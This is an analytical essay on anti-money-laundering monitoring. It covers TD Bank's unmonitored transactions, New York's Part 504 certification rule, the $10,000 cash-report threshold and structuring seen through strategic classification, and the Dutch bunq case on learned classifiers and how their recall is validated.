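By 2018 TD Bank had also effectively stopped sampling activity below its thresholds to see whether it should have reported it. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. Yet in 2018 one of its senior US compliance executives told a committee that staff did this sampling for each threshold, and criticised another bank for abandoning it. Such tests would probably have exposed some bad thresholds, but to find the missing ACH payments, reviewers would have had to sample from the bank's full transaction records.

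TD Bank agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to the Justice Department and $450 million to the OCC. FinCEN set a $1.3 billion penalty and credited part of those payments against it, leaving $757 million. The three payments total about $3.1 billion. The Federal Reserve's $123.5 million penalty does not add to the total because the Justice Department credited that amount of the bank's forfeiture toward it, as NYU's compliance blog explains. The bank also had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

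### Did it help that people could read the rules?

Readable rules made it possible for investigators to describe the failures precisely. They could compare the Zelle thresholds with Zelle's limits and see the problem without running any software. They could also apply the abandoned cash scenario to old deposits and count the alerts it would have raised.

But the largest failure, that 92% of transactions went unmonitored, had little to do with how any scenario was worded. Finding it required comparing the transactions the bank processed with those its software examined. The same comparison works for a learned classifier, which would have had the same gap if it had received the same partial data. Auditors could also have run old deposits through a saved copy of a classifier, so counting the missing alerts did not strictly require readable rules either. The Zelle thresholds are the best example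 of a fault that readable rules made easier to find.

A sceptic could object that people knew about the gaps for years and reading the rules changed nothing, which is largely true of the bank's own staff. In October 2021, a manager told a colleague that criminals would consider the bank an "easy target" because its scenarios were old.

Auditors and regulators repeatedly criticised how the bank developed and maintained its scenarios, but they may not have known that most transactions bypassed the software. FinCEN found that independent testing had failed to check the bank's coverage assessments properly. The 2017 assessment correctly reported that the bank did not monitor domestic ACH payments. Later assessments reported that the software covered ACH payments, but it covered only international ones. The bank had never traced which types of transaction reached the scenarios.

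The bank also gave regulators incomplete or misleading answers. In July 2021 it told the OCC that it conducted "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. According to FinCEN, the bank repeatedly cited such scenarios to at least one regulator without describing their parameters. An examiner who obtained the thresholds and knew Zelle's monthly limit could have spotted the mismatch quickly. The bank also did not volunteer the ACH gap to prosecutors, though the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) describes the gap as "well-known". Prosecutors took this omission into account when they set the bank's cooperation discount at 20%.

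The TD Bank case is weak evidence that readable rules are useless to auditors, since the auditors seem not to have examined the parts that mattered most. It is stronger evidence that a regulator should require an independent check of which transactions a safeguard covers, whether the safeguard is a set of written rules or a learned classifier. Someone also has to be able to make the bank act on the result, because TD Bank's employees could explain exactly what was wrong but couldn't approve the budget to fix it.

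### New York's Part 504

Part 504 of New York's banking regulations addresses several of these failures. It took effect in January 2017 and covers banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters regulated by the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016). It does not directly cover TD Bank, a national bank that the OCC supervises. NYDFS adopted the rule after finding serious shortcomings in monitoring at several major institutions. It generally attributed these shortcomings to weak governance and accountability at senior levels.

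According to the text on Justia, a legal database, a firm must document its current detection scenarios and their assumptions, parameters and thresholds, and keep analysing whether they remain relevant. An examiner can therefore ask why a threshold is $10,000 and expect a written answer. The firm must also test its monitoring from end to end, before and after putting it into use. Where relevant, these tests include the data mapping, transaction codes, scenario logic and final output.

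The data requirements may be even more useful. A firm has to identify every relevant data source and check that complete and accurate records reach the monitoring system. If TD Bank had done this properly, it could hardly have kept reporting that it covered ACH payments when it covered only international ones. Part 504 also requires adequate funding. If a firm finds that its monitoring needs material improvement, it must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and make that record available to the regulator.

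Part 504 does not ban learned classifiers. It allows manual or automated monitoring, lists model validation among the relevant tests, and applies its requirements "to the extent they are applicable". A bank using a classifier might struggle to document its logic as a scenario, but it could trace the data feeds just as a bank using written rules could. Part 504 also does not require firms to monitor every transaction or achieve a particular recall, so a firm could document an exclusion thoroughly and still be wrong to think it safe.

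Each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the firm complies. In FAQs reproduced in Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017), NYDFS said it expects full compliance and set April 15 as the deadline. The certificate makes it harder for senior people to plead ignorance, though they may sign one that is wrong.

NYDFS has penalised firms for improperly certifying their compliance. NYU's *NYDFS Issues Enforcement Action Against Industrial Bank of Korea* reports that the bank certified compliance with Part 504 even though NYDFS had found it out of compliance during the 2018 examination cycle. The bank paid $35 million. In 2022 Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million, partly over an improper certification. Clifford Chance's *NYDFS flexes enforcement muscle in crypto markets* (2022) reports that the firm had relied on manual monitoring for too long, set its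 alert threshold too high and built up a large backlog. The US subsidiary of Shinhan, a South Korean bank, later paid $10 million over an incorrect certification and other violations. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with bank for compliance failures* notes that NYDFS had examined the subsidiary seven times in less than ten years.

All three settlements also covered breaches of other rules, so it is unclear from the totals how much Part 504 added to the penalties. At the two Korean banks, examiners had raised problems repeatedly before the settlements, and the annual certificate requirement evidently did not lead the banks to fix them. But enforcement cases are a poor sample for judging the rule, because they leave out any bank that repaired its monitoring before signing.

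## The $10,000 cash report: a published threshold and how people avoid it

US banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. TD Bank set the thresholds in its monitoring software itself, but the $10,000 threshold has been in public federal regulations since 1972. It is therefore a good test of what happens to a written rule when the people it targets can read it.

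### The duty to report and the ban on avoiding it

The report is formally called a currency transaction report. Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other cash businesses file it. It lists the name, address and taxpayer number of the person handling the cash. Filing one is not an accusation of wrongdoing, and homeland security officials say these reports largely reflect lawful activity.

Someone with $27,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The following year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury required banks to add up a customer's cash transactions. A bank must treat several transactions in one business day as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and either the cash paid in or the cash taken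 out totals more than $10,000. This applies across branches and cash machines.

The rule is readable, but banks interpret it differently. Some banks that GAO interviewed record who is handling the cash in every transaction, and one large bank does so starting at $500. Three other large banks do not collect this information for transactions below $10,000. If a courier makes several smaller deposits into different customers' accounts, a bank that records who handles the cash may be able to connect them, while a bank that doesn't would not learn that the same courier made them.

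*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) weakened the criminal ban. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 in blackjack debt and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino said it would have to report the payment, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He bought cashier's cheques at several of them, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal.

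The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that this required them to know that structuring was a crime. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that people may split up cash for reasons that are not obviously wicked, such as keeping it from a former spouse. Congress responded within the year by removing the wilfulness requirement from the structuring offence. Prosecutors now have to prove that the person knew about the reports and acted to evade them, which is the standard the trial judge had used. The offence carries up to five years in prison, even if the money is legal.

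### Twenty million reports a year

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The number of cash reports is high partly because the $10,000 threshold, set in 1972, has not been adjusted for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

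From 2014 to 2023, businesses filed about 167 million cash reports, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's main search portal. This figure may understate how many reports investigators read, because they can see the main details in a list of search results without opening the report. It may also overstate the number, because a bulk download counts thousands of reports as opened even if nobody looks at them.

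In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 91% considered the cash reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought doing so would have been about as efficient.

Few investigations start from a cash report. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, are among the few who track how many do, and they opened about 35 cases a year that way from 2020 to 2022. In 2025, 11.7% of their investigations began with some kind of bank filing, and 9.2% of those began with a cash report, or about 1.1% of all their investigations. Yet two thirds of the investigations they opened had a main subject who appeared in at least one cash report. Agencies mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect.

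The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that 46% of the agency's investigations that year had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. This doesn't show that investigators would have lost 46% of their cases if the threshold had been $20,000, or even that those reports helped. Nearly 80% of the investigations had a main subject with a suspicious activity report, and many subjects probably had larger cash reports too.

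Banks recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year in suspicious activity reports from 2019 to 2023. That count includes people with an innocent explanation and leaves out anyone who split their cash well enough that no bank noticed, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Nobody can calculate the recall of the $10,000 rule from these counts, because nobody knows how much dirty cash moves in amounts below the threshold.

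### Gaming as a calculation

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple mathematical model of this behaviour. It opens with the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting pupils on that basis. Parents respond by buying an attic full of books nobody reads.

The model is a game with two players. First, the designer publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects each case. It can be a written rule or a learned one. Each person then looks at f and decides whether to change their case from x to some other case y, at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a person chooses the y that maximises

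f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 to a rejected person, so they change their case only if some change that gets them accepted costs less than 2. The designer scores a point whenever f's decision on the changed case matches the correct decision on the original. A designer who anticipates these changes chooses the f that will perform best after people respond, which may not be the f that best fits the data collected beforehand.

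Suppose a shop owner has $27,000 in cash and would pay up to $500 to avoid a report. Each extra trip to the bank costs $50 in time, and each $9,000 left in the safe costs $10 a day in theft risk. The table shows the cheapest way to deposit the money in three equal parts without a report.

| What the rule adds up | Timing of the three $9,000 deposits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it looks at single transactions | All on one day | $100 |
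| Deposits on the same business day | On three consecutive days | $130 |
| Deposits over any seven days | One a week for three weeks | $310 |

Under the single-transaction rule, three deposits totaling $27,000 in one afternoon trigger no report. The weekly rule requires a report even if the owner spreads the deposits from Monday to Friday. The owner would still wait, at a cost of $310, to avoid a report, but someone willing to pay only $200 would not.

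Adding up deposits over a week works better against people who constantly have new cash to deposit. If a drug dealer takes in $27,000 every week, waiting does not help under the weekly rule, because only $10,000 a week can go into the bank unreported and the other $17,000 piles up. Under the same-day rule, the dealer could deposit $50,000 unreported over five business days. The longer period also produces more reports on honest businesses. A café that deposits $2,000 a day, six days a week, would stay well below the daily limit but exceed the weekly one every time.

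Aggregation works because it replaces a feature that is easy to change with one that is harder to change. A launderer can easily alter the size of a single deposit, but lowering the total means getting less money into the bank. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about spam on a Brazilian social network, where a spammer can easily reword a message but defeats its purpose by removing the link to malicious software. On data from that network, their method, which accounts for how hard features are to change, beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of that difficulty were somewhat wrong.

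They also prove that a designer can efficiently find a classifier close to the best possible one if the cost has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is intractable. So a regulator can't expect to calculate a rule that takes every response into account, though it can often tell which features are easy to fake.

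### Moving the threshold

A designer who expects gaming can also move the threshold. Suppose the aim is to flag everyone with more than $10,000, and people will hide up to $4,000 to avoid a report. In the model, the solution is to publish a threshold of $6,000. Someone with $11,000 can then get down only to $7,000, and is still flagged. In the model, a customer with an innocent $7,000 still avoids a report by hiding $1,000. But most real customers would deposit the full $7,000 and be reported, and splitting it to avoid the report would be a crime. A lower threshold therefore burdens honest people more than the model implies.

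FinCEN has tried much lower thresholds near the Mexican border, in temporary orders aimed at drug cartels. The orders cover money services businesses, such as currency exchangers and money transmitters, but not banks. In March 2025 FinCEN set the threshold at $200 in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas. It also encouraged businesses to report transactions that seemed designed to stay under that amount, according to McGuireWoods' *FinCEN Narrows Focus on Southwest Border* (2025). Businesses sued, and a federal court issued a restraining order, as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) reports. That September FinCEN (2025) replaced the order with one starting at $1,000, partly to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses.

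The next version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), ran from March to September 2026 and covered areas in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. Court injunctions exempted some Texas businesses and all businesses in the two California counties the order listed. The current order keeps the $1,000 threshold but covers only certain ZIP codes in New Mexico and Texas. It runs until March 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

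With a $1,000 threshold, the shop owner would need 28 transactions to split $27,000, which would cost $1,350 at $50 for each extra trip. But people choose the cheapest way to avoid a report, which here may be driving to a business outside the listed ZIP codes. The orders are public, so anyone can look up which ZIP codes are listed. Neither the March order nor FinCEN's announcement of the current one gives figures for how many reports the lower thresholds produced, how many cases followed or how much cash moved elsewhere. The litigation and the burden on businesses are better documented than any effect on the cartels.

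Nationally, the pressure is to raise the threshold instead. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise it from $10,000 to $30,000 and update it every five years. ICBA (2026), a community bankers' association, reports that the committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026. The bill went to the full House in March. The Treasury may also act on its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that the department is considering higher thresholds that also take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

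With a $30,000 threshold, the shop owner could deposit all $27,000 at once and would have no reason to split it. The higher threshold would spare many honest customers, since GAO found that even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the reports filed in 2023 by 65%. It would also remove some evidence. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime, and the IRS investigators objected to GAO's suggestion that the government could raise it without making the reports less valuable. Under the model, Bessent's idea of counting the length of the relationship is attractive because nobody can quickly make an account ten years old, though a launderer might still find somebody who already has one.

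### Secrecy

A learned classifier usually has no published threshold, so a person who wants to get past it has to guess. In the model this makes gaming harder, because some attempts will fail and some people will make bigger changes than they needed to. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution". Information leaks, and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, since each attempt that passes or fails is evidence of where the boundary lies. They can work out a pattern across hundreds of figures in the same way as a single dollar amount, though it usually takes more attempts.

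How long the secret lasts depends largely on how much effort or risk an attempt involves and whether the person sees the result. A filter that refuses a request, as an AI company's misuse classifier may do, shows the result immediately. A bank's alert is silent, and federal law forbids the bank to tell customers that it has reported them. A launderer may find out only months later, when the bank closes the account or the police arrive. This protection comes from keeping the alert silent, so a hidden written rule could provide it as well as a learned classifier.

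About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, so a threshold that all their cashiers have to apply couldn't stay secret for long. A bank can more easily keep its own monitoring thresholds secret from everyone except examiners, but then outsiders can't criticise them. If TD Bank had published its Zelle thresholds, someone would probably have noticed quite soon that they were almost impossible to reach, although launderers would have noticed too.

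A designer can also disclose only part of the rule, such as that the threshold lies between $3,000 and $10,000. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a designer who publishes a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and proves that choosing the best set is NP-hard in general. Theory therefore gives regulators no simple formula for how much to disclose, and they will have to decide case by case.

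### Random review and penalties

Random review, like the random tax audits mentioned earlier, does not depend on a secret. If a bank examines 2% of cash deposits chosen by lot, splitting becomes riskier, because each extra deposit is another chance of selection. With three deposits, the chance that the bank reviews at least one is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

Suppose a review would expose the shop owner's plan and lead to $10,000 in penalties. The expected penalty is about $588, which raises the cost of splitting under the same-day rule from $130 to about $718. That is more than the $500 the owner gains by avoiding a report. A dealer who makes three such deposits every week for a year has about a 96% chance of at least one review.

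Random review is weak where it assumes that a reviewer who sees one $9,000 deposit will recognise the plan behind it. It is also expensive. For a bank with 10 million cash deposits a year, reviewing 2% means 200,000 reviews, or full-time work for about 32 people at twenty minutes per review. The expense is easier to justify because the same reviews give an auditor the random sample needed to estimate what the bank's other rules or classifiers miss, although a much smaller sample would be enough for that purpose alone.

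Penalties for evasion work best when the rule is public. Prosecutors have to show that the person knew about the cash report and meant to avoid it, which is easier when the threshold is well known and has not changed for fifty years. Homeland security investigators told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove what a suspect knew. If a secret classifier replaced the threshold, prosecutors could not show that a person had deliberately stayed under a known limit, so they would generally have to prove the underlying crime.

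The published threshold also makes other safeguards more useful. Officials from many agencies told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid the cash reports, and that this makes the criminals easier to detect in other ways. A series of $9,000 deposits is suspicious, and a learned classifier can look for that pattern and for less obvious versions of it. This is a good argument for using a readable rule alongside a classifier, even when most launderers know how to avoid the rule. The argument rests mainly on what investigators say, because nobody has measured how many of the 900,000 structuring entries a year lead to a launderer. Some entries certainly concern people with nothing to launder. Bankers told GAO that customers who dislike giving their personal details sometimes split a large transaction when they hear about the report, and the bank may then have to report them as suspicious.

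## bunq and the Dutch banks: evidence for learned money-laundering monitoring

A launderer can keep every deposit below a published limit, so some Dutch banks now use learned classifiers that weigh many features of a customer's behaviour at once. One of them, bunq, took its supervisor, the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank, DNB), to court and won on several points in October 2022. The ruling was narrower than the approval of AI that much of the press reported, and the case did not establish how much laundering bunq's system catches.

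### What DNB demanded

bunq is an online bank in Amsterdam whose customers make all their payments through an app. Dutch law requires a bank to establish what a new customer wants an account for, and then to keep checking that the customer's transactions fit. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, bunq gave each new customer a "regular user profile", with limits such as an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. It had derived the profile from customer data with the help of AI, and the vast majority of its customers stayed within it. When someone stepped outside, bunq asked questions and changed the profile if necessary.

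These limits are as easy to read as TD Bank's thresholds. So the most disputed part of bunq's "AI" was at least partly a short list of readable conditions derived from data, much like Rudin's list for predicting arrests. bunq's transaction monitoring combined written rules with machine learning.

DNB objected that bunq was assuming the purpose of each account. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, DNB wanted the bank to explicitly ask every new customer what the account was for. DNB also argued that if all retail customers started with the same profile, bunq couldn't tell which transactions were unusual for any one of them. In July 2019, DNB issued an instruction, a formal order for bunq to change its approach.

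Both sides had a point. A launderer who is asked what an account is for will presumably answer "salary and groceries", and the law firm Bird & Bird argues in *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* that a bank usually learns more from transactions than from customers. But someone can also launder money while staying within the profile. A person who receives €9,000 once a week and sends it on the same day moves about €39,000 a month with only eight or nine incoming and outgoing payments, and the balance never reaches €10,000. The profile would not flag that person, so bunq would have to catch them through its transaction monitoring.

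### What the tribunal decided

The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, ruled in the case on 18 October 2022.

| Issue | Who won | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the account | bunq | The law does not prescribe how a bank must establish it |
| Transaction monitoring | bunq | DNB had not proved a breach |
| Outside validation of the repairs, and a declaration by management | bunq | Neither was necessary to end the breaches |
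| Source of customers' money | DNB | bunq had not investigated it sufficiently |
| People who ultimately own a business customer | DNB | bunq had not properly established who they were |
| Politically exposed persons, such as ministers | DNB | bunq had broken the rules on extra checks |

On the first point, the tribunal accepted that a bank can assess a customer's risks from a reasoned assumption. It took a similar view of business customers, whose files bunq had updated from information it already held. DNB's complaint about transaction monitoring depended largely on its complaint about the profiles, so it mostly failed too. Neither law firm describes any test of how many launderers the monitoring caught or missed.

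On the day of the ruling, bunq (2022) told its users that the court had ruled firmly in favour of its "technology-driven philosophy". Computable reported that the bank was allowed to use machine learning after all. Dutch News' *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023) described the ruling as a finding that DNB had been wrong to ban screening with AI. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported more precisely that DNB had not proved that bunq's method broke the law. In *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), DNB acknowledged that it had not sufficiently substantiated some of the breaches and listed the ones it had proved.

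The court's reasoning would also have protected a bank that drew up its customer profiles by hand. The law specifies a result and leaves the method to the bank, and a supervisor who alleges a breach has to prove it. The ruling is understandably read as a win for AI, since bunq used AI and DNB lost on the points that involved it, but DNB's failure to prove a breach does not show that the method works.

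### The fine that followed

After the ruling, DNB reduced two fines it had imposed on bunq in 2020. In August 2023 a Rotterdam court ordered a much larger cut, which Dutch News put at 85%. The court still agreed that bunq had broken the law in several customer files. Neither side appealed.

By then DNB had examined bunq again. In May 2025 it fined the bank €2.6 million for insufficient monitoring of high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. In its decision on bunq's objection to the fine, DNB (2025) accepted that the design of the monitoring was primarily up to the bank, and declined to discuss bunq's account of how effective its mix of rules and machine learning was. It looked only at whether the files showed that bunq had monitored its customers properly. This approach makes a breach easier to prove, but it meant that DNB didn't compare the rules with the machine learning.

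DNB found 24 of the 36 files it reviewed deficient and described four in detail in its decision imposing the fine, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025). One customer traded in flowers and had a profile that predicted €20,000 to €40,000 a month. The monitoring system raised many alerts, and bunq asked for an explanation. The customer replied that it expected far more, about €1.5 million a month by the analyst's reading, and that it bought from the Netherlands, Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia. Its transactions showed no trade with the last four countries. It was also receiving large sums from Russia and Belarus and dealing with companies it had never mentioned. The analyst concluded that the documents "show full transparency from the user" and cleared the account.

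In this file, the analysts failed to do their job, although the software had worked at least in part. DNB found the same problem more widely. Analysts often closed alerts without giving a reason, or gave one that nobody could follow, and their choice of which transactions to report seemed largely arbitrary. The system had also failed to flag some striking transactions. The fine is therefore evidence mainly about bunq's investigations and less about its automated monitoring.

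The 24 deficient files also don't show what share of bunq's files were deficient, because DNB had chosen high-risk customers whose data looked odd. It used a learned model, an isolation forest, to help find the private customers among them. The model repeatedly splits customers into groups at random values, and a customer who ends up alone after a few splits is probably unusual. bunq, which had defended its own use of machine learning in court, complained that this method risked bias and was a black box. DNB replied that the model only flagged files worth reading and that its supervisors made the final choice. That seems a good answer, because the fine is based on what people found in the files, which an auditor can check without understanding the model.

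bunq also pointed out that eight of ten more recent files met the legal standard. This may reflect real improvement, although bunq had picked four of the ten itself. DNB rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to the courts on 24 November. The appeal was still pending when DNB last updated *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), on 18 December 2025.

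DNB has since fined a much older bank, ABN AMRO, €8.5 million under the same provision, which applies whatever technology a bank uses. The fine was for structural shortcomings in the bank's monitoring of some high-risk customers in 2023 and 2024, according to NL Times' *ABN Amro fined €8.5 million for inadequate money laundering checks* (2026).

### How banks propose to show that a model works

If the law leaves the method to the banks, they need a way to show that a learned monitor works. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper from August 2026, proposes one. The association represents banks that want to use these models, but it is fairly candid about what the evidence can't show.

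A bank starts with the list of laundering risks that Dutch law requires it to keep, and writes down how each would show up in its data. Basic structuring has only a few signs, such as repeated cash deposits within a short time. A written rule can cover a simple risk like this, but the association still advises banks to test the rule, because a model may do better. In VAT carousel fraud, traders move goods around a circle of EU countries and disappear with the tax they have collected. This fraud has many signs, and none is enough by itself. The association thinks learned models are better here if the bank has enough past examples to train them.

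The bank then builds features, which are the figures the model receives, and links each one to a named risk. For instance, it links the number of cash deposits per week to structuring, and transfers to certain countries to high-risk geography. Some features lower the score, such as regular payments to government agencies. An auditor can read the list of features and risks even if the model's weights are unintelligible. If no feature relates to invoices, the model is unlikely to detect false invoicing. The presence of such a feature is much weaker evidence that the model does detect it, because the model may give the feature almost no weight.

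A bank can feed all these features into one general model, which can learn that cash deposits followed by transfers abroad are more suspicious than either alone. But the bank will find it hard to see or control how well a general model covers any particular risk. Alternatively, it can use a set of focus models, one for each risk, each with its own threshold. If the structuring model performs badly, the bank can rebuild it without changing the others, and an analyst can see at once which risk raised an alert. A focus model may even be a set of written scoring rules. However, separate models tend to miss combinations of risks, and a bank may end up with many models to maintain.

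Banks also have to decide whether the model triages alerts raised by written rules or scores every customer itself. Triage, as at the Hong Kong bank mentioned earlier, saves work but can't find a launderer whom the rules missed, so the system's recall can't exceed that of the rules alone. A model that scores every customer can find new cases, but it can also miss cases that the rules would have caught.

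To measure recall, the bank checks what share of its past suspicious activity reports the model would have flagged. The association mentions 95% as a possible target where the bank has enough good examples. It also advises keeping all of a customer's transactions in either the training data or the test data, since a model trained on some of a customer's transactions may recognise the customer instead of the behaviour.

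A model can have high overall recall and still miss every case of a rare risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 past reports concern human trafficking. A model that misses all 20 and catches everything else has a recall of 98%. The association therefore wants banks to sort the missed cases by risk and check that no risk is over-represented. Analysts have to sort them by hand, because explaining why a missed case scored low doesn't show which risk it belonged to.

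To find cases that nobody has reported, the association recommends below-the-line samples. It admits that these are usually small, because analysts have little time for them, and that reviewers often take shortcuts, such as not contacting the customer. Shortened reviews probably find fewer missed cases than full ones. The flower trader's account looked acceptable to an analyst who had the customer's letter but did not compare it carefully with the transactions.

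### Dividing an alert between risks

When a general model flags a customer, the bank still has to work out which risk the model has detected. The association suggests using Shapley values, which divide the customer's score among the features that contributed to it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its partners.

Suppose the average customer scores 0.05. Counting only a particular customer's cash deposits raises the score to 0.25, counting only their transfers abroad raises it to 0.15, and counting both raises it to 0.85, above the bank's cut-off of 0.8. How much each feature adds depends on which is counted first, so the method averages each feature's contribution over every order.

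| Order | Added by cash deposits | Added by transfers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits first | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Transfers abroad first | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.80, exactly the difference between this customer's score and the average. In general, for a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

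where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the average score when the model knows only the features in S. With hundreds of features there are far too many sets to try, so software estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. SHAP, one of the explanation tools that researchers have fooled, is based on this method.

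The association then divides each value by the cut-off. In the example, the alert counts as 0.45 / 0.8 ≈ 0.56 of a structuring alert and 0.35 / 0.8 ≈ 0.44 of a high-risk geography alert. Adding these fractions over a year gives an approximate number of alerts for each risk, and doing the same for alerts that led to a report gives the number of reports.

These figures would help a bank notice that its model almost never raises alerts about a risk it should cover, although the association points out that the risk may be rare. They are less useful for showing that a risk is covered well. The association treats many alerts for a risk as a sign of good coverage, provided the features are linked to the right risks. But a model that flags every café for its cash takings would also produce many structuring alerts, and it might not catch any launderers. Shapley values show what moved the score, but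 someone still has to find out whether the customer was laundering money.

### Replacing the old rules

The association rejects a general requirement that banks run their old rules and new model side by side for, say, a year and switch only if the model finds everything the rules find. It calls the standard of "no SAR left behind" (a SAR is a suspicious activity report) unrealistic because every system misses something, and says the new one should only have to show a net improvement. It wants the bank and everyone else involved to agree in advance what evidence will count, so that parallel runs don't drag on.

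Suppose the old rules produce 10,000 alerts a year, of which 100 lead to a report. The model produces 5,000 alerts, of which 130 lead to a report, but only 85 of those reports are among the original 100. The bank has lost 15 reports, gained 45, and halved the number of alerts it has to review. If the 15 lost reports were a random assortment, it would be hard to justify keeping the old rules because of them.

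It would be different if ten of these reports came from a single structuring rule, because the bank would then have opened a gap that a launderer could find and use repeatedly. If that rule raises 300 alerts a year, the bank can keep it alongside the model and recover the ten reports for at most 300 more alerts. That is at least one report for every 30 alerts, compared with one in 38 for the model. This is a stronger reason to keep the rule than a general preference for readable rules, because it is based on how many reports the rule recovers and how many alerts it adds.

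A bank can find out about the lost reports by running the model on old data. It can't use old data to judge whether the model's new alerts are any good, because nobody investigated those customers. The association suggests testing samples of the new alerts, which may well be enough. A parallel run tests them more directly if investigators work through both sets of alerts, and it also shows how the model performs on current behaviour. So it seems reasonable not to require a long parallel run in every case, but a bank that skips one should have investigated a decent number of the new alerts in some other way.

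### What past investigations leave out

The method's biggest weakness is its labels, the past verdicts the bank uses to train and test the model. A label may record that an analyst escalated a case, that the bank filed a report, or that it closed the account. The association says none of these is a gold standard, and true recall remains uncertain because past investigations may have missed cases.

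The uncertainty can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers launder money. The bank has reported 400 of them, mostly for structuring, and has never noticed the other 600, who use false invoices. It then tests two models.

| | Caught among the 400 reported | Caught among the 600 unnoticed | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 380 | 60 | 95% | 44% |
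| Model B | 340 | 360 | 85% | 70% |

The bank sees only the measured recall, so it chooses Model A even though it catches far fewer launderers. Model A meets the 95% target because it has learned to imitate the bank's old system. A bank that tests written rules against its past reports has the same problem, but a model trained on those reports also learns to miss what the bank failed to report.

Labels can be wrong as well as missing. A bank might use verdicts like the analyst's decision on the flower trader as training labels. If bunq had trained a triage model on many such verdicts, the model could have learned to treat large, unexplained payments from Russia as harmless and close similar alerts automatically. Nothing in DNB's decisions suggests that bunq did this. But a bank can't expect to train a sound classifier on arbitrary reporting decisions, and a supervisor should probably check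 the quality of the investigations before trusting any recall figure.

The error can also reinforce itself. Investigators mostly look at customers the system flags, so most new labels come from those customers. Those it does not flag stay unlabelled and count as harmless. The association warns of a similar loop in which a model trained on biased decisions produces more of them.

One remedy is a model that detects unusual behaviour without labels, as DNB's isolation forest did. The association recommends such models for new kinds of laundering, but notes that unusual customers often turn out to be innocent and that the model can detect only what its features capture. Banks can also use outside information, such as reports from the Dutch agency that receives their filings. A police investigation into a customer the bank never flagged reveals a miss that the bank's own records would not have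 shown, though this test still leaves out launderers nobody has noticed.

### Comparing rules with models

The association says that rules often produce many false positives and that models can reduce them, but it gives no figures for either claim. Software vendors commonly claim that 90 to 95% of alerts from rule-based monitoring are false, but they have an interest in a high number. The number also depends on the same labels, so an alert counts as false when an analyst wrongly clears a launderer. The flower trader's alerts would have made bunq's monitoring look less precise than it was.

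A fair comparison would run both systems on the same customers and allow each the same number of alerts. Investigators would review the alerts together with a random sample of customers neither system had flagged, without knowing which system, if any, had flagged each customer. The bank would report the results for each risk separately. It would probably find that rules do well on some risks and models on others, as the association's advice on structuring implies.

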